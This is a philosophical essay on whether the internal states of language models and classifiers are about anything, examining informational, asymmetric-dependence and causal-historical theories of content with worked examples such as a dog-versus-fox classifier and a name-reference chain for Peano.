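# Whether external causes can explain what the internal states of artificial systems are about

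## What it means for a machine's state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) introduce the term in *Intentionality* by contrasting beliefs about icebergs with icebergs themselves, which are not about anything. Desires, memories, perceptions, sentences, pictures and maps can also be about things. Engineers now talk about computers in the same way, describing a pattern of numbers inside a neural network as representing Paris, a position on a game board, or the fact that a noun is plural. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true, and about what would make them true. Some appeal to the pattern's causes outside the machine or to the training that shaped it. Others appeal to how the machine is organised now, or to whether it has any conscious experience.

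The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano brought it back from medieval philosophy in 1874. A person's beliefs and judgements are about something, just as their intention to finish an article is, so the word has no special connection to intending to act. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as one example among many.

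### Vehicles and contents

A belief that Paris is crowded, a street map with a blue line for the river, and a thermometer whose column stands at 20 degrees each involve a physical item that is about something. Philosophers call the item the vehicle and what it represents the content. The vehicle is ink on paper for the map, a column of liquid for the thermometer, and presumably some brain state for the belief. The contents are, respectively, that the river runs here, that the air is at 20 degrees, and that Paris is crowded. The content determines the conditions under which the vehicle is correct. A vehicle need not resemble its content (nothing in the believer's brain is crowded), and different vehicles can have the same content, as when an English and a French sentence both mean that Paris is crowded.

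Content also differs from the object a state is about, if there is one. The name "Zeus" stands for nobody, yet Speaks counts it as a case of intentionality because it purports to be about someone. A person can want a two-ton diamond even though no such diamond exists.

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network recalculates these vectors using the other tokens, and at the end the network gives a probability to every token that might come next: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model gives a high probability to "be". In pre-training, an algorithm measures the error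 between the prediction and the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using example conversations, human rankings of rival answers, or checks on whether an answer is right.

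Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations, which are the numerical states of the units while the network processes an input, vary from one input to the next and are the usual candidates for vehicles. If a pattern appears whenever the text concerns Paris, whether it contains "Paris" or "the capital of France", an engineer will probably call the pattern a representation of Paris. This label may mean very little, since Millière and Buckner observe that practitioners use "representation" loosely, for any pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, find a marked lack of agreement about the word across psychology, neuroscience and AI. The choice of vehicle is also unsettled. Fintan Mallory, a contributor to the symposium, argues against settling on any single kind of component, such as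 the neuron, the pattern of activation or the region in the space of possible activations.

### Why a state with content must be able to be wrong

A thermometer on a sunny wall reads 35 degrees while the air in the street is at 25. The reading is wrong if it is about the air temperature, but right if it is about the temperature of the thermometer's own bulb. The liquid behaves the same way in either case, so nobody can tell whether the reading is wrong without first settling what it is about.

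Philosophers often hold that a state must be able to misrepresent, meaning that its content can fail to match how things are, in order to represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why with an example. A state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days.

It is hard to explain how a state can misrepresent something. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if a cat causes it every time it occurs. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and mistakes it for a cat. Because a fox has now caused the state, the theory implies that the state never represented cats. It represented cats-or-small-foxes, so Joan is right. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.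 Any account of content, for brains or for machines, must explain why the state represents only cats when foxes can also cause it.

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are" and not "is", and researchers can look for a pattern of activation that occurs with plural subjects. If the model produces a plural verb after a singular subject, the pattern may have misrepresented the subject as plural, or one event in the network may simply have caused another, with nothing in it that could be right or wrong. Millière and Buckner describe how to gather evidence using a probe, a small program that reads information off activations, to show whether the pattern took its plural value on that sentence. Researchers can then intervene to shift the pattern to its singular value, and if the verb becomes singular, the pattern caused the error. Millière and Buckner add that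 this test applies only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness. Without one, the experiment shows only what caused the verb.

### Original, derived and intrinsic

People clearly set the standard of correctness for many artefacts. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine, built in the United States, that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Worthless metal slugs sometimes put it into the same state, which counts as an error only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where for some years vending machines could not distinguish the quarter-balboa coin from a quarter. Because its owners there want it to detect balboas, the same state is now about balboas, and American quarters count as slugs.

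A thing has derived intentionality when it is about something because minds interpret it or assign it a use. Printed words are the standard example. A row of ink marks is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. Original intentionality does not depend on anyone interpreting the state or assigning it a meaning. Most people would say that a thought about Napoleon has original intentionality, since it is about him whether or not anyone else interprets it that way. Many philosophers accept this about thoughts but deny that the states of machines have original intentionality. On their view, a chess computer's states are about the position on the board only because people built it and use it as a chess computer.

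Not everyone accepts that original intentionality exists. Dennett compares a written shopping list with a remembered one and argues that whatever stores the items in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), reply that Dennett's discussion fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. A smaller disagreement concerns the definition. Speaks calls intentionality original only if nothing else with intentionality explains it, which is stricter than requiring only that it not depend on interpreters. Suppose that a language model's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because the people who wrote its training text referred to him. The word then refers to him even if no reader interprets it, but the writers' intentionality explains why it does. Its intentionality is therefore derived by Speaks's definition but hard to classify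 under the looser one.

The word "intrinsic" causes the most trouble because writers use it in two senses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the states of a language model have "intrinsic meaning", by which they mean meaning that does not depend on the interpretations of external agents such as humans. This is the same as original intentionality. Elsewhere in philosophy, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of anything outside it, such as a coin's mass but not its price. *How Does Mind Matter?* uses this second sense when it lists as widely accepted the thesis that the brain's intrinsic properties do not determine the content of mental states.

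Content that is intrinsic in the strong sense would also be original, since interpreters are outside the system, but original content need not be intrinsic. For example, a frog's visual system goes into a certain state when a fly passes. Nobody has to interpret the state for it to be about flies, but it may be about flies only because flies caused such states in the frog's past, or in its ancestors' past, and helped to keep the frogs alive. Its content would then be original without being intrinsic. Many philosophers think that human thought is like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on their view, two people who are physical replicas "from the skin in" could differ in what their thoughts refer to. It is clearer to call content "original" if it is independent of interpreters and "intrinsic" only if it is independent of everything outside the system.

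Much of the argument about machines depends on confusing external causes of content with attribution of content. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière look back at their paper, objects that meaning enters a language model "from outside, through attribution", and holds responsible the people who produce the training text, set the training targets and interpret the outputs. These people contribute in different ways. Interpreting the outputs is attribution, and content that depended on it would be derived. Writing the training text is a cause in the model's past. If depending on outside causes were enough to make content derived, human thoughts would also be derived on any view that traces thoughts about water to encounters with water. Setting the targets is harder to classify, because someone who sets a target may thereby assign a use. Stegemann also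 claims that no causal relation could ever amount to intentionality, and the distinction between causes and attribution doesn't answer that claim.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that language models have intrinsic content. A reader who takes "intrinsic" in its strong sense will think the model has that content regardless of its past. Coelho Mollo and Millière's position is nearly the reverse, since they explain the content by the model's causal links to the world and by its training.

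### Content without a mind

A state can have content even if the system it belongs to has no mind. Maps and thermometers, for example, have derived content. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have original content, but they state explicitly that this does not imply that the models understand language, have minds or are conscious. They think grounded states may be a step towards these things but are probably not enough for them.

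A further premise could block this separation. Brentano held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality. Words and gauges look like clear counterexamples to the second half, so Speaks restates it as the claim that only mental phenomena have *original* intentionality. If that claim is true and a network's states have original content, then the network has mental states. But Speaks insists that the claim is substantive and needs an argument beyond the meaning of the word "intentionality".

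### Two places to look for an explanation

Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, though she has never seen him. Her belief is a state inside her, but it would not be the same belief if it were not about Jospin, who may be far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses this example to raise the question of how a state can be both local to a person and essentially related to something else. The same puzzle arises over how a pattern of activation on a computer in a data centre could be about the city of Paris. An explanation has to show why the state has any content, and why it has this content rather than another.

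One old idea is that a thought is about whatever it resembles, so what it is about depends on the thought itself. But a thought could resemble more than one thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking uphill, which equally resembles a man walking backwards downhill. Difficulties like this led many philosophers to appeal to causes and history instead. Others still appealed to the system as it is now, but to its organisation or experience rather than to resemblance.

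Philosophers have taken five positions on this. On the informational account, a state is about what it reliably correlates with through causation. On the causal-historical account, a term refers to whatever lies at the start of the chain of uses through which its user acquired it. Teleosemantics ties content to selected functions, which are the effects that led evolution, learning or training to keep or copy a state or the mechanisms that produce and use it. A fourth position explains content by internal organisation, either through the inferences in which a state takes part or through a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among the things represented. Finally, some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that original intentionality comes from consciousness or from special causal powers of the brain. Searle denies that computers have original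 intentionality.

The informational, causal-historical and teleosemantic accounts appeal to factors outside the present system, while the other two appeal mostly to factors within it. The division is not perfectly sharp, because a structural correspondence needs something in the world to correspond to. Some teleosemanticists also include structural correspondence in their theory, requiring that evolution or learning selected the system to exploit it.

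## Content from information: states are about what reliably causes them

People say that smoke means fire, and that twelve rings in a stump mean the tree was twelve years old when it died. Smoke means fire because fire produces it, whether or not anyone sees the smoke or has assigned it that meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who hold causal theories try to refine this sense of "means" until it fits thoughts. They have to account for error, because a person can think there is a fire when there isn't one, but smoke can't mean fire in this sense unless there is a fire.

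### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the informational account its best-known form in a 1981 book. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Take a car's fuel gauge. The needle's position carries the information that there is petrol left if, given that reading, it is certain that there is petrol left, and if it was not certain before. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if the second room were cold.

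Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal that made it 0.91 likely that an animal is brown and 0.91 likely that it is a dog would carry both pieces of information. But it could fail to carry the information that the animal is a brown dog, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. Second, Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, which he calls the xerox principle. A threshold of 0.9 would violate this principle, because two links of 0.91 in a row can leave A only about 0.83 likely given C. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and too weak for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that the next ball drawn is red.

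Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considers the requirement a mistake because real instruments sometimes fail, though not a mistake that ruins Dretske's general plan. Dretske replies that we calculate these probabilities against a background of stable conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but while it is sound we give that possibility a probability of zero. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. With a neural network, someone has to decide whether odd lighting or a corrupted file counts as a real possibility, and the answer changes what information the network's states carry.

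Even so, the definition appeals to people who think about machines because it requires neither an interpreter nor anything alive. Dretske ascribes information to thermometers, voltmeters and radios as well as to neurons, and thinks information existed before minds did. If the numbers inside a network depend lawfully on some condition outside it, they carry information about that condition whether or not an engineer looks at them.

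Carrying information is still not enough for having content. A belief can be false, but a signal can't carry false information, because if a fuel gauge's reading makes it certain that there is petrol in the tank, the tank isn't empty. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, because the button makes it ring, that someone is pressing the button. Yet believing that the bell is ringing is different from believing that someone is pressing the button.

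### A dog detector that fires for foxes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph's pixel values and scores each category on a list. Suppose the output unit labeled "dog" fires, meaning its score passes a threshold, for nearly all dogs and also for some foxes at dusk. Engineers would call the fox firings errors, and the informational account has to explain why they are errors.

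A hypothetical test uses 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of foxes, with 60 of the fox photographs taken at dusk and 940 in daylight. The unit fires for 970 of the dog photographs, 30 of the dusk fox photographs and none of the daylight fox photographs.

| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given that the unit fires | Probability that the unit fires, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
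| Dog | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fox at dusk | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 1.00 | 0.94 |

By Dretske's definition, a firing carries the information that there is a dog or a fox at dusk, but not that there is a dog, because the probability of a dog is only 0.97. If the unit is about the first of these, all 1,000 firings are correct, which is the disjunction problem again. If the required probability were lowered to 0.95, a firing would carry both pieces of information. Choosing the more probable candidate does not help, because "dog or fox at dusk" can never be less probable than "dog".

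The right-hand column looks more promising. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober compare rules that settle content by probabilities alone. On one of these rules, a state is about whichever candidate makes the state most probable. Here that is "dog", at 0.97 against 0.94, and the 30 fox firings count as mistakes. But the result depends on the numbers. If the unit had fired for all 60 dusk foxes, the rule would have made "fox at dusk" the content and the 970 dog firings the mistakes. Roche and Sober require only that a rule give the right answer for some set of probabilities, and they regard passing this test as a minor victory.

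The philosopher Jerry Fodor's objections, collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raise two difficulties for discounting the dusk photographs because the light was poor. If only dogs make the unit fire in good light, it may be about dogs or, equally, about dogs-in-good-light. And even if it is about dogs when the light is good, it could still be about dogs-or-foxes at dusk.

### Dretske's learning period

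Dretske's own solution appeals to learning. A child learning what a bird is sees birds and other animals and is corrected until some structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure is active. It misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird because it developed to carry the information that something is a bird. The strict connection between state and object has to hold only during learning, so mistakes are possible afterwards.

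This solution seems well suited to classifiers, since they literally have a training period. One of Fodor's objections was that human learning has no clear end. A network's training often stops at a definite point, when its weights stop changing, but the same problem arises if developers retrain the model every month.

Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. If the learner had seen a fox just before learning ended, the fox would have set off the state, just as it does afterwards, so it is unclear why the state should be about dogs rather than about dogs or foxes. An engineer can test this on a classifier by taking a copy of the network from just before the last step of training and running it on a photograph of a fox at dusk. The unit will almost certainly fire. If the training set had no such photographs, nothing in the training distinguished dogs from dogs-or-dusk-foxes. The trainers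 would no doubt have labelled the fox "not a dog", but relying on that makes their intentions determine what the unit is about, and Dretske meant to explain content without appealing to anyone's intentions.

Dretske's treatment of another case raises a further problem. Anything that carries the information that a sample is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, so Dretske has to explain why a child who learns from samples of water does not acquire the concept of oxygen instead. He answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and the child will not respond to them as water. What the child has learned depends on which properties cause the response. But the classifier's unit responds to the dusk foxes as well as to dogs. It is apparently sensitive to something they share, perhaps a certain outline, and by Dretske's test this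 shared feature is a better candidate for the content. Dretske allows that a concept may begin as an approximation and improve with time, but this suits a child better than a network whose weights have stopped changing.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the problem without any appeal to learning. On his asymmetric dependence theory, a state is about dogs if it meets three conditions:

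- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not true.
- This dependence holds at a given time, and is not merely a matter of what happened first.

A fox sets off someone's dog-state because the person mistakes it for a dog. If dogs no longer caused the state, foxes would not cause it either, but if the person learned to recognise foxes at dusk, dogs would still cause it. The last condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's, where a bell makes an animal salivate only because food did so earlier. Without this condition, salivation might count as about food.

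Half of this is easy to check in a classifier. Engineers can retrain the network on correctly labelled dusk foxes until the fox firings stop, and the dog firings will normally survive. For the other half, they would have to remove the dog connection and see whether the fox connection disappears too, and the result depends on how they remove it. If they disable earlier units that respond to muzzles and pointed ears, both kinds of firing may stop. If they train the network to reject dogs but keep accepting dusk foxes, only the dog firings stop, and the dependence disappears. The theory needs a principled way to decide which of these changes counts as breaking the law about dogs.

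*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a more basic criticism. It argues that Fodor cannot consider only imaginary cases in which his conditions hold, and must consider whether the laws show this dependence in actual cases. We can check this in a network, and the result isn't encouraging for Fodor. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could also trigger it. Engineers do the equivalent when they write a value directly into a network's unit, and the effect of that value does not depend on any law about dogs.

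It is also unclear why the dependence should exist. We could say that the state means "dog" and that foxes look like dogs, but this uses the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. In a classifier, we can explain the responses without appealing to meaning, because dogs and dusk foxes produce similar pixel values and the unit responds to those values. But then the unit's connections to dogs and to foxes both depend on the pixels, and neither connection depends on the other.

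### Near and far causes

The pixels are a proximal cause of the firing, and the dog is a distal cause, further back in the chain. Let S be the set of all pixel arrays that make the unit fire. A trained classifier normally computes the same score from the same pixels, so a firing makes it certain that the array belongs to S, and vice versa. No fact about the dog is linked to the firing this reliably. If any content satisfies Dretske's definition without exceptions, it is that the pixels belong to S.

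Fodor's theory has the same difficulty. The arrays in S would still make the unit fire if dogs came to look different, but dogs would stop making it fire if the arrays did. The connection with dogs therefore depends on the connection with pixels, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's theory the unit should be about pixels. One could avoid this by treating S as many separate patterns, none of which is essential to the rest. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there may be no law on which all the others depend, in which case the state would have no content by Fodor's conditions.

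### Whether a machine needs contact with the things themselves

A dog in a photograph is connected to the network by little more than light and a camera, but a dog described in text is connected to it through a human writer. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that this second connection is too indirect for the network's states to be about the dog.

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), imagined a machine that converses well enough to pass for a person but has no sense organs and can do nothing except produce sentences. Putnam thought its talk of apples was not about apples, just as a line an ant happens to trace in the sand is not a picture of Winston Churchill, even if it looks like him. He granted that apples are causally connected to the machine, since its designers had seen apples, but he considered this connection too weak because the machine would go on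 talking exactly as before if all apples disappeared.

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) raised a similar difficulty for programs that manipulate symbols purely by their shapes. He compared them to someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more words the learner cannot read. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have meanings that are not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than a dictionary's characters, because training places words with similar uses close together. But even Coelho Mollo and Millière, who credit some models with original content, think a version of the problem arises for vectors, because a vector's relations to other vectors do not obviously connect it to the world.

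*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a language model trained only on text has too little to learn meaning from. The paper defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents.

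Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two castaways. The octopus knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other, and at first the small talk goes well. Then a bear chases the castaway, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "sticks" with sticks. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

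Current models give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, so the argument has failed as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the thought experiment so that the castaways might never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages are not about anything on the islands, which suggests that this intuition never depended on its failure with the bear. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also requires more than aboutness, since it includes an intention to communicate. On most accounts, the frog's fly-detecting state is about flies, even though the frog intends to communicate nothing by it.

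In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen answer the worry that the arrangement of symbols does not determine what the symbols refer to, and that arrangement seems to be all a language model has.

One reply is that people are often in the same position. Nearly everyone who has an opinion about uranium has only read or heard about it, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys the debate, notes that people can also refer to the Andromeda galaxy and the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having perceived them.

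The reply is right but limited, because Harnad's dictionary example was never meant to show that a learner must encounter everything directly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) allows that definitions can supply the remaining words once the learner has acquired enough words by some other means, almost certainly through the senses. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words that would require. Someone who reads that uranium is a heavy, silvery metal has lifted heavy things and seen silvery ones. A model trained only on text has no words learned through the senses to start from. The uranium case therefore shows that a thinker does not need contact with uranium to think about it, but leaves open whether the thinker needs contact with at least some things.

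Mandelkern and Linzen give an example that also removes the starting stock. As *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) recounts it, a man called Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber, and a text screen is his only access to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen believe that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Anyone who agrees has to give up the demand for earlier sensory contact. I suspect many readers will be less sure about Izzy than about uranium, and a defender of the demand may think it important that Izzy has a human brain.

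### Rain at second hand

Suppose it rains on half of all days. An observer writes a one-line weather report, which is right 90% of the time on both wet and dry days. A language model processes the report, and one of its activations takes a "rain" value or a "dry" value, matching the report 95% of the time. The weather affects the activation only through the report.

The activation matches the weather when both steps go right or when both go wrong, so the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Mutual information measures how much, on average, one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely outcomes and symmetric errors it is

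I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and p is the probability of a match. With p = 0.86, the activation carries about 0.42 bits about the rain, out of a possible 1. With p = 0.95, it carries about 0.71 bits about the report.

So information can reach a system indirectly, even if the system has no sensors. Putnam's complaint does not apply here either, because if it stopped raining for good, the reports would change and so would the activation. It applies with more force to what a model retains from training once its weights stop changing. Contact with the world through a user's text still differs from perception. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* classifies it as inherited, because someone else did the perceiving and nothing in the exchange corrects the system if that person was wrong.

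The activation carries more information about the report than about the rain. With a perfect observer, it would carry 0.71 bits about each, so the amount of information still would not select the rain. Dretske's stricter definition does not select the rain either, because the activation carries neither piece of information if we include the errors, and both if we ignore the possibility of error.

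Roche and Sober prove that the advantage of the nearer cause is no accident of the numbers. Let X be rain, C a report of rain, and B the activation's "rain" value. When X affects B only through C,

P(B | X) − P(B) = [P(C | X) − P(C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B)] / (1 − P(C)).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.40 × 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.36, so rain raises the probability of the activation by 0.36, while the report raises it by 0.45. The report has the larger effect whenever rain makes the report more likely but not certain, and the report makes the activation more likely.

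Choosing whatever makes the state most probable gave the right answer about dogs and foxes, but it therefore gives the wrong answer about rain. Choosing the cause that is most probable given the state can work better. If a hundred different wordings all produce the same activation, rain may be more probable, given the activation, than any one wording. But this rule turned "dog" into "dog or fox", and "one wording or another" may still be more probable than rain. Roche and Sober examine eight basic rules, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations, and find that none solves both problems. Versions that use correlation or mutual information also fail. One odd rule, which compares squared probabilities, solves both but fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem. They conclude that the search should continue.

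None of this shows that the activation is about the report. The activation would stay the same if the weather changed while the report did not, but a person's visual state would also stay the same if the dog changed while the light reaching the eye did not, and we don't conclude that people see only light. The 0.42 bits don't show that the activation is about rain, either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that "not every effect of a cause is a representation of its cause", and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about mappings between a network's states and the world. Some further fact has to single out the rain. One candidate, described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is the state's function in a larger system.

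## Content from a chain of use: reference inherited from human speakers

A name can refer to just one of the many causes of its use. Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician, died in 1932, yet people who write "Peano" still refer to him. On the causal-historical account, this is because they learned the name from other people, who learned it from others, and so on back to people who used it for Peano himself. The name need not be a reliable sign of anything. Someone who points at a photograph of another mathematician and says "That's Peano" has still used Peano's name, but has made a mistake, so the disjunction problem doesn't arise in its usual form.

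### How names reach people who know almost nothing

An older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, explains reference by what speakers know. As Koch summarises it in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, competent users of a name associate it with a description, and the name refers to the one thing that the description fits, or fits best. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people often refer to someone successfully even when the description they associate with the name is poor or false. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist cannot distinguish him from other famous physicists, such as Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman with "Feynman".

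In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point with Peano. A logic student called Luke first hears of Peano from a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, though Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke texts the claim to a friend. If his "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. But the message seems to be a false claim about Peano. Luke might instead rely on the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, suppose that both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel", and that only later generations named them "Peano" and "Gödel". Luke would still refer to Peano, even though the description would not fit him.

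In Kripke's own account, someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A new speaker joins the chain by hearing the name from someone already in it and intending to use it for the same thing. Kripke offered this as a sketch, not a complete theory. Most of the difficulty in applying it to machines comes from the condition about intention.

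### Water, arthritis and Madagascar

Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like Earth but has a different compound, XYZ, in its rivers instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids the two communities have used it for. Putnam also noted that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. He explained this partly by deference, meaning that ordinary speakers use the word for whatever the experts use it for.

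Tyler Burge made a similar point about thoughts. His example is a man who knows a lot about arthritis but believes he has it in his thigh. Doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints, so the man is wrong. In an imagined community where people also used "arthritis" for a disease of the thigh, a man with the same body and sensations would be right, because his word and the belief he expressed with it would be about something else. People can therefore share a concept that they only partly understand.

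Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's chain sometimes leads to the wrong referent. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, and Europeans began to use it for the island through a misunderstanding. None of them meant to change the name's reference, so the chain should lead back to the mainland. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it, whether or not that information is true. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

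The two theories can disagree about Luke. Suppose the writer of his article had read about Gödel's proof and mixed up the names. The only information Luke associates with "Peano" would then come from Gödel, so on Evans's theory his word might refer to Gödel, while on Kripke's it refers to Peano.

### From the man to the model's output

Peano's parents named him in 1858. Colleagues used his name in letters and journals, students and historians learned it from them, and thousands of web pages now mention his axioms for arithmetic. A developer collects such pages, and pre-training on them makes a model likely to output the name in the contexts where people wrote it. When a user asks who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, a weak model might wrongly answer "Peano". Each step helped cause the next, and if Peano's parents had called him something else, the model would presumably have output a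 different name.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether this output is more like Luke's message or more like an ant trail in the sand that happens to form the same sentence. The ant trail, like the line in Putnam's example, is not about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text is more than an arrangement of symbols, because it consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use". A word's history determines what it refers to even if the user doesn't know that history, just as Luke doesn't know how his word reached him.

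Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that the model's "Peano" refers. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community of speakers, and a model may not belong to one. A parrot that learned "Peano" from its owner also has a causal connection to Peano, so membership must require more than that. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that members may also have to draw some of the usual inferences, such as concluding from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. Models should be able to do that, because they learn connections between words from text. Their positive evidence is that models converse in ordinary ways. This separates models from ants and parrots, but it is odd evidence because it shows competence, which matters little to reference on this theory.

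In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapt Evans's theory so that it no longer mentions minds. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* quotes a principle from the book, under which a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. A model trained only on Luke's article might then use "Peano" to denote Gödel. A model trained on thousands of pages would denote Peano even if a few of them were muddled, since he is the source of most of what they contain under his name.

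Evans used "information" to mean beliefs, which Koch assumes language models lack. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to beliefs is its statistical data about the words that surround a name. These data come from texts, so on his view the name refers to the dominant source of what the texts' writers associated with it. Koch extends his conclusion beyond proper names. On Kripke's account, speakers fix the reference of "gold" by applying it to samples and to whatever is of the same kind, and then pass the word on as they would a name. Koch argues that words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", can work the same way. A model inherits these words after people have fixed their reference, so it doesn't need to inspect samples.

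### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke thought that a speaker could receive a name and still leave the chain. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is causally connected to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. Kripke excluded such cases by requiring that the speaker intend to keep the name's existing reference.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye conclude that a model cannot inherit a name merely by receiving it. For them, it is enough that a speaker has a concept that explains how she later uses the name, even if she makes no conscious decision. A person who learns "Peano" from a web page acquires a concept of Peano, and she would need a second concept if she then called her aardvark Peano. They argue that a language model has no such concepts, because training teaches it only which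 tokens follow which. They add that the same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words.

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary for reference, but they think it would have to be slight. It cannot be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke refers to Peano without one. It also cannot require thinking about speech communities, since young children refer without doing so. That leaves an implicit intention to use the word as others do. They leave open whether models can have this intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

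Koch tries to do without the intention to use a name as earlier speakers did. He notes that people usually say a familiar name automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker has not decided to use the name differently. When a speaker first learns a name, something must connect her uses to earlier ones, and in people an intention does this. Koch argues that training does it in a language model, since developers build models to keep using words as they are used in the training text. The model cannot decide to name an aardvark Napoleon, so it does not need an intention that rules this out.

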